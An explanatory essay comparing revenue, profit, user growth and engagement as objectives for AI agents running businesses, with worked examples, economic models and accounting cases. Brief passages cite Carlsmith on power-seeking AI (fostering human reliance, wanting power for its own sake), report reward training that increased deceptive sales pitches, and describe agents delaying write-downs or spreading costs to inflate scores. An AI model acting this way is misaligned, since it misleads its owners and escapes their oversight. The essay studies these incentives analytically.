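# Revenue, profit, user growth and engagement as objectives for AI agents: what each rewards acquiring

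## What do the four objectives measure, and what counts as acquisition?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by reading messages, using software, spending money and reacting to the results. Researchers and companies have begun to let such agents run small businesses, many of them simulated. They usually judge how well an agent runs the business by a number from the business's own records. Four such numbers are common. Revenue is what customers pay, profit is what remains after costs, user growth is how many customers the business adds, and engagement is how much customers use the product. An *objective* is the number that people tell, pay or train an agent to make as large as possible.

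The choice of objective matters because an agent can raise each measure by acquiring different things. An agent scored on new customers has a reason to spend all its savings on advertising, while one scored on profit has a reason to consider how much the advertising will earn. The evidence on whether real AI agents respond to these incentives is still early.

### One month's books

Suppose an agent runs a small business that sells meal plans through an app for $10 a month. The business starts June with 980 accounts and $20,000 in savings. Each account costs $3 a month to serve, and fixed costs such as rent and software come to $4,500 a month. If June is ordinary, 20 people join, nobody leaves, and each customer opens the app 12 times.

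Now the agent tries an offer: new customers pay half price for their first month. It takes $4,000 out of savings to advertise the offer, and 420 people join instead of 20. The extra 400 are less keen than the rest and open the app only 5 times each. With these made-up figures, the two versions of June look like this:

| | June without the offer | June with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,000 | $11,900 |
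| Cost of serving accounts | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Fixed costs | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Advertising | $0 | $4,000 |
| **Profit** | **$2,500** | **−$800** |
| User growth | 20 | 420 |
| Visits, all accounts together | 12,000 | 14,000 |
| Visits per account | 12 | 10 |
| Savings at the end of June | $22,500 | $19,200 |

Revenue and user growth rise, profit turns into a loss, and engagement rises or falls depending on whether the owner totals or averages the visits. An owner who judges the agent by user growth would be pleased, while one who judges it by profit would want an explanation for the missing $3,300.

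A longer accounting period could change the result for profit. If all 400 extra customers stay on at full price, together they bring in $2,800 a month more than they cost to serve ($7 each), and the business makes up the shortfall in August. If they all cancel at the end of June, the business never makes up the shortfall.

### Revenue, profit, user growth and engagement

Revenue is the money a business receives or books from sales, before it subtracts any cost. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares the income statement to a staircase, with total sales on the top step, a deduction on each step down and profit at the bottom. Discounts come off near the top, which turns gross revenue into net revenue. The meal-plan business's 420 newcomers pay $5 each after the discount, which reduces June's revenue by $2,100, from $14,000 at list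 price to $11,900. An agent scored on the list-price figure could hand out discounts all month without lowering its score.

Profit, which accountants also call net income, is revenue minus the costs that belong to the same period. Advertising is one of those costs. So is a share of the price of any long-lived equipment, since companies spread that price over the years of use. An experiment by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, shows how far profit and revenue can part. AI agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days, with an instruction to maximise this figure:

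*Net income = revenue − cost of goods sold − operating expenses − interest paid + interest received*

The researchers had each model run the same coffee roaster. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $37,276 in revenue, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5.5's $35,560. But Opus's net income was $5,577 against Sonnet's $15,925, because Sonnet kept 52 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods and Opus kept 24. Both models had the same objective, so the gap in net income reflects how well they traded. It also means that we can infer rather little about profit from high revenue.

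User growth is the increase in the number of accounts or active users over a period, so it depends on who counts as a user. Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu discuss a common measure in *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a 2010 paper from Google: the number of people who used a product at least once in the past seven days. They point out that, in theory, this number could rise even if every user left each week and new ones took their place. An agent scored on this measure gains nothing by keeping last week's users if replacing them is easier. Companies choose their own versions of the measure. SEC guidance published in the Federal Register (2020) lists total customers, active users and net customer additions as examples of business metrics, and the SEC generally expects a company that reports one to define it and explain how it is calculated.

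Engagement is how much existing users use a product, measured in time, visits or messages. Rodden and colleagues advise reporting it as an average per user, since the total can rise just because there are more users. This happened with the June offer, when the 980 old customers still opened the app 12 times each. People who run social media feeds tend to define engagement more narrowly. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) use "engagement" only for actions on a particular item, such as a click, a comment or time spent watching. They count daily users and sessions as "retention", the choice to come back. Neither definition requires that users enjoy the product. According to the Google paper, page views can rise because a confusing design makes people click around looking for a way out.

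### Money, users and leverage

*Acquisition* means gaining control of a resource. Business pages use the word for one company's purchase of another, which is more clearly called a "takeover". The emphasis on control comes from accounting. The AASB's *The elements of financial statements*, a chapter of Australia's accounting framework, defines an asset as "a present economic resource controlled by the entity as a result of past events".

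Three resources matter for an agent in business: money it can spend; users, including their accounts, contact details and attention; and *leverage*, the ability to make customers, suppliers or rivals comply because they depend on the agent. If customers keep years of recipes and shopping lists in the meal-plan app and cannot take them elsewhere, many will put up with a price rise. A farm that sells most of its vegetable boxes through the app will accept worse terms than a farm with ten other buyers. The June table has no line for leverage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists increasing human reliance on an AI system among the ways such a system might seek power.

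"Leverage" here means power over others, such as a company's ability to dictate terms to its suppliers, which it can have without owing any money. In finance, the word usually means borrowed money, which investors measure by comparing a company's debts with its owners' stake.

A business can also acquire money without earning it. If the owner puts another $10,000 into the meal-plan business, its savings rise by $10,000 but its revenue and profit don't change. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards companies in many countries follow, excludes owners' contributions from income for this reason. A bank loan doesn't change revenue or profit on the day it arrives either, because it brings in cash and an equal debt.

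### Counting, needing and pricing a resource

An objective *counts* a resource when gaining more of it raises the score by definition. Revenue counts money from customers, user growth counts accounts, and engagement counts attention.

An objective *needs* a resource when the resource is not part of the score but helps to raise it. User growth needed money in June, because the $4,000 paid for the adverts that brought in the accounts. Philosophers call this an instrumental reason, a reason to want something because it helps to get something else. Carlsmith argues that money, computing power and social influence are instrumentally useful for a very wide variety of objectives.

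Carlsmith's example from practice is a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks. After the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over, the hiders learned to reach the ramp first and lock it away. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but they benefited from keeping it from the seekers. A business with rivals might have the same reason to acquire something. Carlsmith cautions that the environment is very simple and that it is unclear how much planning to credit the players with.

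Finally, an objective *prices* a resource when it subtracts the cost of acquiring or holding it from the score. Profit prices new accounts. Each of the 400 extra customers cost $10 in advertising and $3 to serve, and paid $5, so each reduced June's profit by $8, for a total of $3,200. The other $100 went on discounts for the 20 people who would have joined at full price anyway. Revenue and user growth do not subtract advertising costs.

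One objective can involve several of these relations at once. Profit counts the money customers pay, needs accounts to get that money, and prices the adverts that attract those accounts. Leverage is harder to classify because none of the four objectives counts it, several may need it, and whether any prices it depends on whether creating dependence costs money.

Resources are stocks, and the four objectives are flows. A *stock* is an amount at one moment, such as $20,000 in savings or 980 open accounts on 1 June. A *flow* is an amount over a period, such as June's sales or June's sign-ups. Accountants report stocks on the balance sheet, which shows what a company owns and owes on a given date, and flows on the income statement, which covers the period between balance sheets. The SEC's *What is an income statement?* gives an example of a flow adding to a stock: net income moves at the end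 of each month into retained earnings, the running total of profit that the business has kept.

Revenue measures the money coming in from customers, not the $20,000 already in the bank. User growth is the number of people who join minus the number who leave, so the 980 who stay don't add to it. Profit is a slight exception because savings can earn interest. The coffee simulation pays interest on cash and includes it in net income, so an agent there scores a little just by holding money.

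### Prompt, training reward and selection

An AI agent can receive its objective in its instructions, as in most experiments so far with agents that run businesses. In the coffee simulation, each agent received one written prompt with the rules, the scoring formula, its role and its starting resources, but no advice on strategy. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so replacing "net income" with "revenue" would give the same model a different objective.

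Reward training changes a language model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what text it is likely to produce. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model behaves in ways that scored well during training, even if nobody ever told it what the score was.

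*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) contains a simple version of this. El and Zou had small language models write competing sales pitches for electronics products, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. They kept the pitch the majority preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, discarded the loser, and trained the model to produce more text like the winner. They did the same for social media posts with simulated readers.

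Their results are one reason to doubt that experiments with prompts can show what training would produce. Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose after training on customers' choices, from 0.91% to 1.43% in Qwen3-8B and only slightly, from 2.28% to 2.41%, in Llama-3.1-8B. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 3.97% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 6.64% for Llama. The study used small models and artificial audiences, and it measured honesty rather than acquisition, since the models had no savings or customer base to accumulate. Still, it shows that training on a reward can sometimes override an instruction.

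A further, more speculative reason is that a system might come to want power for its own sake because power went along with good performance in training, a possibility Carlsmith allows for. If an agent trained on user growth through thousands of simulated months in which spending its savings improved its results, it might keep buying customers after its owner switched it to profit. An experiment that only changes the prompt cannot detect such a habit, because it gives the model no chance to form one. Such an experiment could also overstate how acquisitive a trained agent would be. A model told to "maximise revenue" might imitate a ruthless manager from the books it learned from, whereas training with realistic setbacks would have made it more careful.

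The remaining route is selection, in which people compare agents by a score and keep the winner. Online platforms already choose product features this way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's overall goals, such as revenue or daily users, from what they call launch objectives, the metrics used to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a new feature goes live. The owner of the meal-plan business could try two agents for two weeks and keep the one that brought in more revenue. Neither agent would need to know it was being compared. If one happened to spend the savings more freely, the owner would probably keep that one.

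The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first. In the coffee simulation, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average revenue ($45,778), but Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest average net income ($15,925, compared with Astra's $14,369). That lead is small, given that each average covers three runs and results varied by thousands of dollars between runs. The length of the trial can also change the result. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which some users got a feed with fewer of the filters that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

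## Why does an agent paid on revenue spend more than one paid on profit?

The half-price offer in June raised the meal-plan business's revenue but turned its profit into a loss. An agent paid on revenue would run the offer again in July, because its score leaves out the costs. An agent paid on profit also advertises, but stops once further adverts cost more than they earn.

### Baumol's sales maximiser

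Economists first met this problem in human managers. In 1958 William Baumol proposed that large firms try to maximise their sales rather than their profit. By sales he meant revenue in dollars, not the number of goods sold (Chirat, 2020, *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*). Baumol thought that managers, who run big companies that other people own, had their own reasons to prefer size. A larger firm directly raises their pay and widens the range of activities they control, which higher profit does not. Falling sales also drive away customers, retailers and the people who supply the firm's capital.

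Baumol's first draft had a flaw, which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith pointed out by letter. The draft used sales to explain how firms set prices but profit to explain how they invest. Baumol admitted that sales and profit could not each be more important than the other, and he settled on a compromise in which the firm pursues sales only while profit stays above a minimum:

*Maximise revenue, provided that revenue − production costs − advertising ≥ minimum profit*

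A profit maximiser therefore stops spending on *outreach* (the advertising, messages and offers that bring in customers) when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of *margin*, the price minus the cost of serving a customer. A revenue maximiser keeps spending as long as another dollar brings in any revenue, until its profit falls to the required minimum or, if nobody has set a minimum, until it runs out of money.

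A revenue maximiser that could change only its price might never get down to the minimum profit. Cutting the price raises revenue only until the new customers no longer make up for the lower price everyone else pays. If profit is still above the minimum at that point, the firm can raise revenue further by spending the surplus on advertising. *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model* (Haveman and De Bartolo, 1968) works out the version of Baumol's model in which price, output and advertising can all vary, and finds that the revenue maximiser puts its surplus profit into advertising until only the minimum is left.

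This result depends on more advertising always bringing in at least a little more revenue, which can't be true once everyone in town has seen the advert. A course text from INFLIBNET, India's university library network, describes another objection, which it credits to an economist named Shepherd. If rivals match a firm's price cuts but ignore its price rises, revenue and profit may both peak at the same output, and the two kinds of firm would then produce the same amount. They could still spend different amounts on advertising. Baumol (1972) says in *On the Theory of Oligopoly* that his model "does not pretend to generality" and rests on his "rather spotty observation" of some American firms.

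### A worked example

Suppose the meal-plan business starts a month with no customers and no fixed costs, and that each customer costs $6 to serve. The number of customers depends on the price, *p*, and the amount spent on outreach, *A*:

*Customers = 2 × (20 − p) × √A*

Nobody pays $20 or more, and each dollar off the price adds the same number of customers. The number of customers rises with the square root of outreach spending because the first adverts reach the keenest people, so the business must spend four times as much to get twice as many.

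A profit maximiser chooses its price first. Its total margin is proportional to (p − 6) × (20 − p), which is largest halfway between $6 and $20, at $13. At that price total margin is 98√A, so profit after spending A on outreach is 98√A − A. Another dollar of outreach adds 49/√A dollars of margin, so the agent spends until that falls to one dollar, when √A is 49 and A is $2,401. The business then has 686 customers and revenue of $8,918. Serving them costs $4,116 and outreach costs $2,401, which leaves a profit of $2,401.

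Suppose instead that the agent is paid on revenue and may not lose money. If it kept spending $2,401 on outreach, it would cut the price to $10, where revenue peaks at $9,800. That would leave a profit of $1,519, which the agent could not trade for more revenue by changing the price again.

Once the agent can also choose how much outreach to do, it spends the surplus on it. At a price of $10, it could afford $6,400 of outreach before profit reached zero, for a revenue of $16,000. It does better by raising the price to $12, which leaves $6 per customer for adverts instead of $4. It can then afford $9,216 of outreach and takes in $18,432 from 1,536 customers, slightly fewer than the 1,600 it would have at $10. In their general version, Haveman and De Bartolo also found that, because goods cost something to produce, the revenue maximiser charges more than the price at which revenue peaks and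 spends the extra margin on advertising.

The last dollar that an agent paid on revenue spends on outreach brings in a dollar of revenue but only 50 cents of margin. An agent maximising profit would have spent $6,815 less.

An agent paid on the number of users, with the same rule against losses, would give up some outreach to pay for a lower price, since a lower price also attracts customers. It would charge $10.67, spend about $7,588 and end up with about 1,626 customers. The table shows each agent's plan to the nearest dollar. The last column shows the revenue agent's plan when it has $400 of savings that it is allowed to lose.

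| | Profit | Revenue, no loss allowed | Users, no loss allowed | Revenue, may lose $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $13 | $12 | $10.67 | $12 |
| Outreach | $2,401 | $9,216 | $7,588 | $10,000 |
| Customers | 686 | 1,536 | 1,626 | 1,600 |
| Revenue | $8,918 | $18,432 | $17,345 | $19,200 |
| Cost of serving customers | $4,116 | $9,216 | $9,756 | $9,600 |
| **Profit** | **$2,401** | **$0** | **$0** | **−$400** |

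The minimum-profit rule limits how much the revenue agent can spend. If the owner required a profit of $2,401, the revenue agent would have to make the same choices as the profit agent. The lower the owner sets the minimum, the more the revenue agent can spend. With no minimum and unlimited funds, it would charge $10, the price that maximizes revenue, no matter how much each customer cost to serve. If that cost rose to $11, it would lose $1 on every plan it sold.

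### Why outside money becomes valuable

The $400 of savings adds nothing to the revenue agent's score unless the agent spends it. Spending it lets the agent raise its outreach from $9,216 to $10,000, which increases revenue by $768. Setting the price a few cents below $12 would add less than $2 more.

The profit agent gains nothing from extra money unless it starts with less than $2,401. It already buys all the outreach that pays for itself, and spending another $400 on adverts would lower its profit by about $15.

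So a revenue objective rewards an agent for obtaining and spending money, not for holding it. Customers are one source of money, but the agent has just as much reason to ask the owner for a larger budget, look for investors or take out a loan. Revenue is counted before interest, so an agent scored only on this month's revenue would borrow on very bad terms. If it borrowed $400 today and had to repay $800 in July, June's score would still rise by $768, and an owner who looked only at that score would think the business was growing.

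An agent paid on revenue over a longer period spends more carefully, because repaying expensive loans leaves a business less to spend on adverts. Baumol allowed for this in a second model in 1962. According to Chirat, the firm in that model maximises the growth rate of its sales, and profit becomes a means to that end. The economist Robin Marris put more emphasis on the profit a firm keeps to pay for its growth. An agent with a growth target would therefore have a reason to earn a profit, since profit is one of the cheaper ways to pay for next year's outreach.

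### When owners choose a revenue objective on purpose

Baumol's managers pursue sales at their owners' expense. But owners who care only about profit may sometimes want a manager who pursues sales, because of the effect on rivals. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers described it in 1985, and the best-known version is in Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

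Their model has two firms, each with an owner and a manager. The owners first choose how to pay their managers, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts. Each manager maximises a mixture of profit and revenue, in which α is the weight on profit:

*Manager's objective = α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − α × costs*

The manager pursues a weighted average of profit and revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. When α is between 0 and 1, the manager behaves as if each dollar of cost were only α dollars, and so produces more than a manager who pursues profit alone.

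Suppose the two firms make boxes of chocolates for $6 each. Each firm decides how many to make, and the total then determines the price, which starts at $25 and falls by $1 for every thousand boxes sold. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition. If both managers pursue profit, each firm makes 6,333 boxes and earns a profit of about $40,100, according to Fershtman and Judd's formulas.

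Now one owner lowers α to about 0.21. That manager will make 9,500 boxes, and the rival knows it. Since so many boxes will push down the price, the rival's best reply is to cut back to 4,750. The sales-minded manager wins a larger share of the market because the threat to produce so much is credible. The first owner's profit rises to about $45,100, and the rival's falls to about $22,600.

But the other owner can do the same. When both choose their best contracts, α is about 0.37 at each firm, the price falls from $12.33 to $9.80, and each firm earns about $28,900. Customers gain, but both owners would have earned more if both had paid on profit.

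The result reverses when the firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. If one firm cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both lose. Each owner therefore sets α above 1, which penalises sales, so that the manager keeps prices high. Prices rise and both firms earn more. Sklivas, also writing in 1987, likewise found that managers who compete on quantity behave more competitively than profit maximisers would, while those who compete on price behave more like colluders.

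The number of rivals also matters. Fershtman and Judd find that owners return to paying for profit when their firm has no rivals to scare off, or has hundreds and cannot scare them all. They suggest that the same logic could apply to advertising. If a firm's adverts cause its rivals to advertise less, its owner has a reason to reward the manager for advertising more than is profitable.

These models make the strong assumptions that owners alone set managers' contracts and that the contracts are public and hard to change. Fanti, Gori and Sodini found in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that when managers bargain with owners over their contracts, pay for sales can disappear under both kinds of competition. The second assumption would be hard for the owner of an AI agent to meet, because the owner can rewrite its prompt in a minute and would have to persuade rivals that the version they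 read is the one in use.

### Can a sales maximiser earn more profit?

In *Sales or Profits?*, Brady (2025) again considers firms that compete on quantity, but each must pursue either sales or profit, not a mixture. He argues that a mixture is hard to put into practice because a manager would struggle to motivate a whole organisation to pursue one.

If the two firms have the same costs and choose different objectives, the sales maximiser always earns more than its rival. Both sell at the same price and make the same margin on each box, and the sales maximiser sells more boxes. That doesn't mean the firm was right to pursue sales, because it might have earned even more by pursuing profit itself. The answer depends on costs. Brady works through examples in which the highest possible price is $25 and a unit costs $6, $8 or $9. If the price again falls by $1 for each thousand boxes, his formulas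 give these profits:

| Cost per box | Both pursue profit | One of each: sales firm | One of each: profit firm | Both pursue sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $40,100 each | $44,800 | $18,800 | $19,400 each |
| $8 | $32,100 each | $33,000 | $9,000 | $2,800 each |
| $9 | $28,400 each | $26,400 | $5,400 | −$5,600 each |

At a unit cost of $6, each firm does better by pursuing sales whatever the other does, so both pursue sales and earn less than half of what they could have earned. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Brady finds that it arises only when the unit cost is below a quarter of the highest possible price. Between a quarter and a third, as at $8, one firm pursues sales and the other does best by pursuing profit. Above a third, both pursue profit.

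Of two firms, the one with lower costs is more likely to pursue sales. Software businesses often have very low costs per customer, which would put them in the range where the model favours sales. But the model leaves out advertising and fixed costs, which are the main expenses for many apps.

### Revenue bonuses in human firms

Companies pay executives on revenue, so we can check whether those executives behave as the models predict. *Reverse causation* makes this difficult. A board that already plans to expand may add a revenue target to the chief executive's contract in the same year. Spending would then rise after the target was added, even if the target had no effect.

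Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, used a 2006 change in US rules, when the SEC began requiring public companies to describe in detail how they set their executives' pay. Companies could publish their pay plans before then, but few did, and boards often departed from the plans they announced. If owners tie executives' pay to revenue to make rivals retreat, doing so should become more attractive once rivals can read the contract and believe it.

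The dissertation behind the article, Bloomfield's *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018), covers 866 firms from 2002 to 2009. In industries that compete on quantity, about 15% of firms paid their chief executives partly on revenue before the rule, and roughly another 10% started in their first year under it. The share that started was over 15% among firms with above-median market shares, which have more power to affect their rivals, and under 7% among the rest.

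The timing also fits, since firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply a year before the others and adopted revenue pay a year earlier. Firms in industries that compete on price showed no similar pattern, and the large firms did not shift similarly towards earnings or cash-flow targets. It is hard to tell which industries compete on quantity, so Bloomfield sorted them in three ways and got similar results each time.

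This is fairly good evidence about why some firms adopt revenue pay, but the evidence on how it affects spending is weaker. When a firm adopted revenue pay, its production costs relative to its assets rose by about 5%. In industries where firms compete on quantity, a firm's production costs were about 2.6% lower when its rivals' reliance on revenue pay was one standard deviation higher, but only after the rivals had to disclose their contracts.

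Bloomfield compared each firm with itself over time and, for the 5% figure, removed the effects of good and bad years in its industry. Neither step rules out that a board introduced the bonus because it had decided to expand, so he calls these results suggestive. They also cover the cost of producing goods, not advertising them, so they test whether revenue pay leads to more output but provide little evidence about outreach.

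Firms may also tie pay to revenue for a less strategic reason. Liu, Srivastava and Yin (2023), in *Alignment between Compensation-Contracting and Value-Relevance Roles of Revenues*, found that firms use revenue in pay contracts when investors can learn something about the firm's value from it that they can't learn from earnings. A young company that loses money while building a large market might be an example. Its spending would rise with or without the bonus, and its shareholders might approve.

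One of Bloomfield's findings suggests that executives care about the target itself. Chief executives with revenue goals were about ten times as likely to narrowly reach the minimum needed for a bonus as to narrowly miss it. If the goals had no influence, we would expect both outcomes to be about equally common.

### Buying revenue through takeovers

An executive who is short of a revenue target can also buy another company. After a takeover, the buyer adds the other company's sales to its own and never deducts the purchase price from revenue. The buyer doesn't deduct the whole price from profit at once either, which is one reason some owners add a capital charge, a fee for the money tied up in what the business owns.

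Early research looked at a less direct incentive. Larger firms tend to pay their chief executives more, so an executive might expand the firm in the hope of a raise. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005) studied pay and the expansion of firms, and Harford and Li (2007) studied the pay of chief executives who carried out takeovers. Reverse causation is a serious problem for this evidence. A board may trust a talented executive with a takeover and also pay that executive well, or it may pay more because the larger firm is harder to run. *Growth promoting bonuses* (2023), a study of about 5,000 takeovers, describes the evidence on pay that rises with firm size, including Harford and Li's paper, as mixed.

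An explicit bonus is easier to study because the contract states the target in advance. *Growth promoting bonuses and mergers and acquisitions* (Bakke, 2026), a later version of the same study, counts a bonus as "growth-promoting" if it depends on a measure of firm size. Over a third of US firms have such bonuses at any given time, and 96% of these bonuses use a revenue target.

Firms with these bonuses made more takeovers, especially of about the size that would help executives reach the target. The study uses changes in exchange rates to deal with reverse causation. When the dollar rises, an American exporter's foreign sales are worth fewer dollars, so its executives may miss the target for reasons unrelated to the board's plans. If executives with a revenue bonus then buy more companies, the bonus is a more likely cause than a general wish to expand. This is a better test than comparing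 firms with and without bonuses, although exchange rate changes can also make some companies cheaper to buy.

On average, the takeovers lost money for the buyers' shareholders. Most of the loss came from buying companies that were a poor fit, and a smaller part from overpaying. Executives who reached their sales targets through a takeover still gained overall, because their bonus was larger than their own loss from the fall in the share price. An AI agent paid only on revenue would own no shares, so it would not have even that loss to consider.

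## Does a profit objective charge the agent for everything it acquires?

An agent scored on profit has to spend more carefully than one scored on revenue. Every dollar it wastes lowers its score by a dollar, so it has a reason to buy something only if the purchase will earn more than it costs. This is why the profit agent in the worked example spent so much less on outreach.

This supports choosing profit when an owner doesn't want an agent to accumulate more than the business needs, but only for resources whose full cost appears in the profit figure before the owner checks it. Some costs appear later or not at all.

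### Costs that arrive late

Accountants subtract an asset's cost from profit as the business uses the asset up, rather than when it buys it. Suppose the meal-plan business pays $12,000 for kitchen equipment that will last five years. The purchase exchanges one asset, cash, for another, so profit doesn't change that day. The business then subtracts $200 a month from profit for 60 months, which is called depreciation, or amortisation if the asset has no physical form. Land doesn't wear out, so its price may never reduce profit.

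If an asset turns out to be worth less than the books show, the business has to record a *write-down*. *IAS 38 Intangible Assets*, the IFRS Foundation's standard for assets without physical form, defines the loss as the amount by which an asset's value in the books exceeds what the business can recover from it. Somebody has to notice the loss before the business can record it, and an agent that keeps its own books has a reason to be slow to notice. In the coffee simulation, a write-down rule changed how the AI agents behaved.

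Advertising usually reduces profit straight away. Under the same standard, a business can't normally record its customers' loyalty as an asset, because it can't make them stay, but customers bought from another company can count as one. If the agent spends $4,000 on adverts, this month's profit falls by $4,000. If it pays a rival $4,000 for a customer list and spreads the cost over four years, this month's profit falls by about $83. An agent scored on monthly profit would prefer the list, even if the adverts would bring in more people.

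The effect can be large when a company treats its own advertising as an asset. In the mid-1990s America Online (AOL), which sold internet access, sent millions of software disks to potential customers. It recorded most of the cost as an asset and spread it over 12 months, later 24. US rules allowed this only if a company had persuasive evidence of how much the new customers would bring in. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of America Online, Inc* (2000), AOL's market was too new and unstable to provide such evidence.

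In the year to June 1996, the asset grew from $77 million to $314 million. AOL had spent the extra $237 million but not yet subtracted it from profit, so it reported a pre-tax profit of $62 million for that year instead of a loss of $175 million. Throughout this period, its operations used more cash than they brought in. In October 1996 AOL announced that it would write off the whole asset, a charge of $385 million. It later settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings, with a civil penalty of $3.5 million.

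The same method would make June's half-price offer look profitable. If the agent spread the $4,000 of advertising over 24 months, only $167 would fall in June, and the $800 loss would become a $3,033 profit, more than the $2,500 the business would have earned without the offer. An agent that was scored on monthly profit and controlled the accounts would therefore advertise much as a revenue agent does, at least until the instalments from earlier offers built up.

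### The owners' money is free

Interest on borrowed money reduces a business's profit, but using money that its owners put in or left in does not, even though the owners could have earned a return on it elsewhere.

Suppose a $1,000 packing machine would add $60 a year to profit after depreciation. An agent rewarded for profit buys it because the purchase raises profit. But if the owner could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the $1,000 would have brought in $100 a year, so the purchase leaves the owner $40 a year worse off.

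A capital charge corrects for this. Accountants call profit after the charge residual income:

*Residual income = profit − charge rate × capital*

With a 10% charge, the machine scores $60 − $100 = −$40, so the agent doesn't buy it. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace date the idea to the 1770s in *Evidence on EVA®*. General Electric named it "residual income" in the 1950s, and the consulting firm Stern Stewart has sold an adjusted version, Economic Value Added (EVA), since the late 1980s.

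Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, uses a textbook argument from 1965 to show how the choice of measure changes what a manager buys. In this version with made-up figures, the owner's money pays for everything and each item costs $1,000:

| Purchase | Added profit per year | Capital charge at 10% | Added residual income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | $200 | $100 | $100 |
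| Delivery bike | $120 | $100 | $20 |
| Packing machine | $60 | $100 | −$40 |

An agent scored on profit buys all three, while one scored on residual income buys only the oven and the bike. An agent scored on return on investment, which is profit as a percentage of the money invested, might buy only the oven. Adding the bike would lower its average return from 20% to 16%, and adding the machine would lower it to about 13%.

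A capital charge also removes the advantage of spreading costs, as long as the agent cares about later years. If the business subtracts $1,000 of advertising in two yearly instalments of $500, the first year's score falls by $600, which is the $500 instalment plus a $100 charge on the $1,000 still in the books. The second year's score falls by $550, because the charge is now $50 on the remaining $500. At a 10% discount rate, these two reductions are together worth $1,000 today, the same as subtracting the full amount at the start. Biddle and colleagues give the general result that the owners' money in the books today, plus the discounted value of all future residual income, equals the discounted value of everything the business will pay its owners.

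An agent scored on a single year would still gain by spreading the cost, because its score would fall by $600 instead of $1,000. A capital charge would also have done little to correct AOL's 1996 figures. A ten per cent charge on the $77 million asset at the start of the year would have been $7.7 million, while AOL had postponed $237 million of costs.

The owner also has to decide what counts as capital. According to Biddle and colleagues, companies generally include only the money in their operating business, so an agent under that rule could hold spare cash without paying a charge on it. Companies also measure capital at the start of the period, so an agent could buy something in January, after the measurement, and sell it in December without paying the charge.

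### Holding on to cash

Profit is the only one of the four objectives that directly rewards an agent for not spending. If customers pay $100 and the agent leaves it in the bank, all $100 counts towards profit. The $100 also counts towards revenue, but it would do so even if the agent spent it all on adverts.

People often use "profit" loosely for three scores: one year's profit, total profit over several years, and the cash in the bank at the end. These scores give an agent different reasons to hold money. The table shows how five events in the first year of a two-year trial would change each score, ignoring interest and tax.

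| Event in the first year | First year's profit | Total profit over two years | Cash after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels a useless $500 subscription | +$500 | +$500 | +$500 |
| It moves $2,000 of advertising costs into next year's accounts | +$2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| It buys land for $12,000 | $0 | $0 | −$12,000 |
| It takes out a three-year loan of $10,000 | $0 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| The owner withdraws $10,000 | $0 | $0 | −$10,000 |

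An agent scored on one year's profit has a reason to push costs into the next year. Scoring it on total profit removes that reason, except for costs it can push past the end of the trial. An agent scored on its final cash balance has a reason to borrow, to pay its bills late, to argue against withdrawals and, near the end, to avoid buying even a good oven. Some experiments in which AI agents run simulated vending machines score them this way.

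Withdrawals don't lower the other two scores on the day they happen. An agent scored on profit might still object to them, because it could have spent the money on things like the packing machine.

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that human managers also object to paying out spare cash. He defined *free cash flow* as the cash a firm has left after funding every project that earns more than the cost of capital. Shareholders would be better off if the firm paid this money out, but managers have reasons to keep it. Payouts reduce the resources they control. Growth tends to raise their pay, as Baumol also thought, and it creates senior jobs into which they can promote people. Keeping the cash also lets managers avoid asking investors for more money and facing their questions.

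Jensen cites a 1984 study in which Gordon Donaldson concluded that the managers of 12 large American firms were maximising "corporate wealth", the purchasing power available to management, rather than the value of the firm. An agent scored on its final balance would do much the same, except that Donaldson also counted credit.

Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink. Instead, its managers kept exploring for oil and bought companies in retailing, mining and office equipment. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration, while other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment.

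Jensen attributes this spending to managers' own interests. But a profit objective could produce some of it even in an agent with no interests of its own. One study he cites found that 30 large oil firms earned less than 10% on their exploration spending in the early 1980s. A project that earns 6% still adds to profit, so an agent with spare cash and no charge for capital would fund it.

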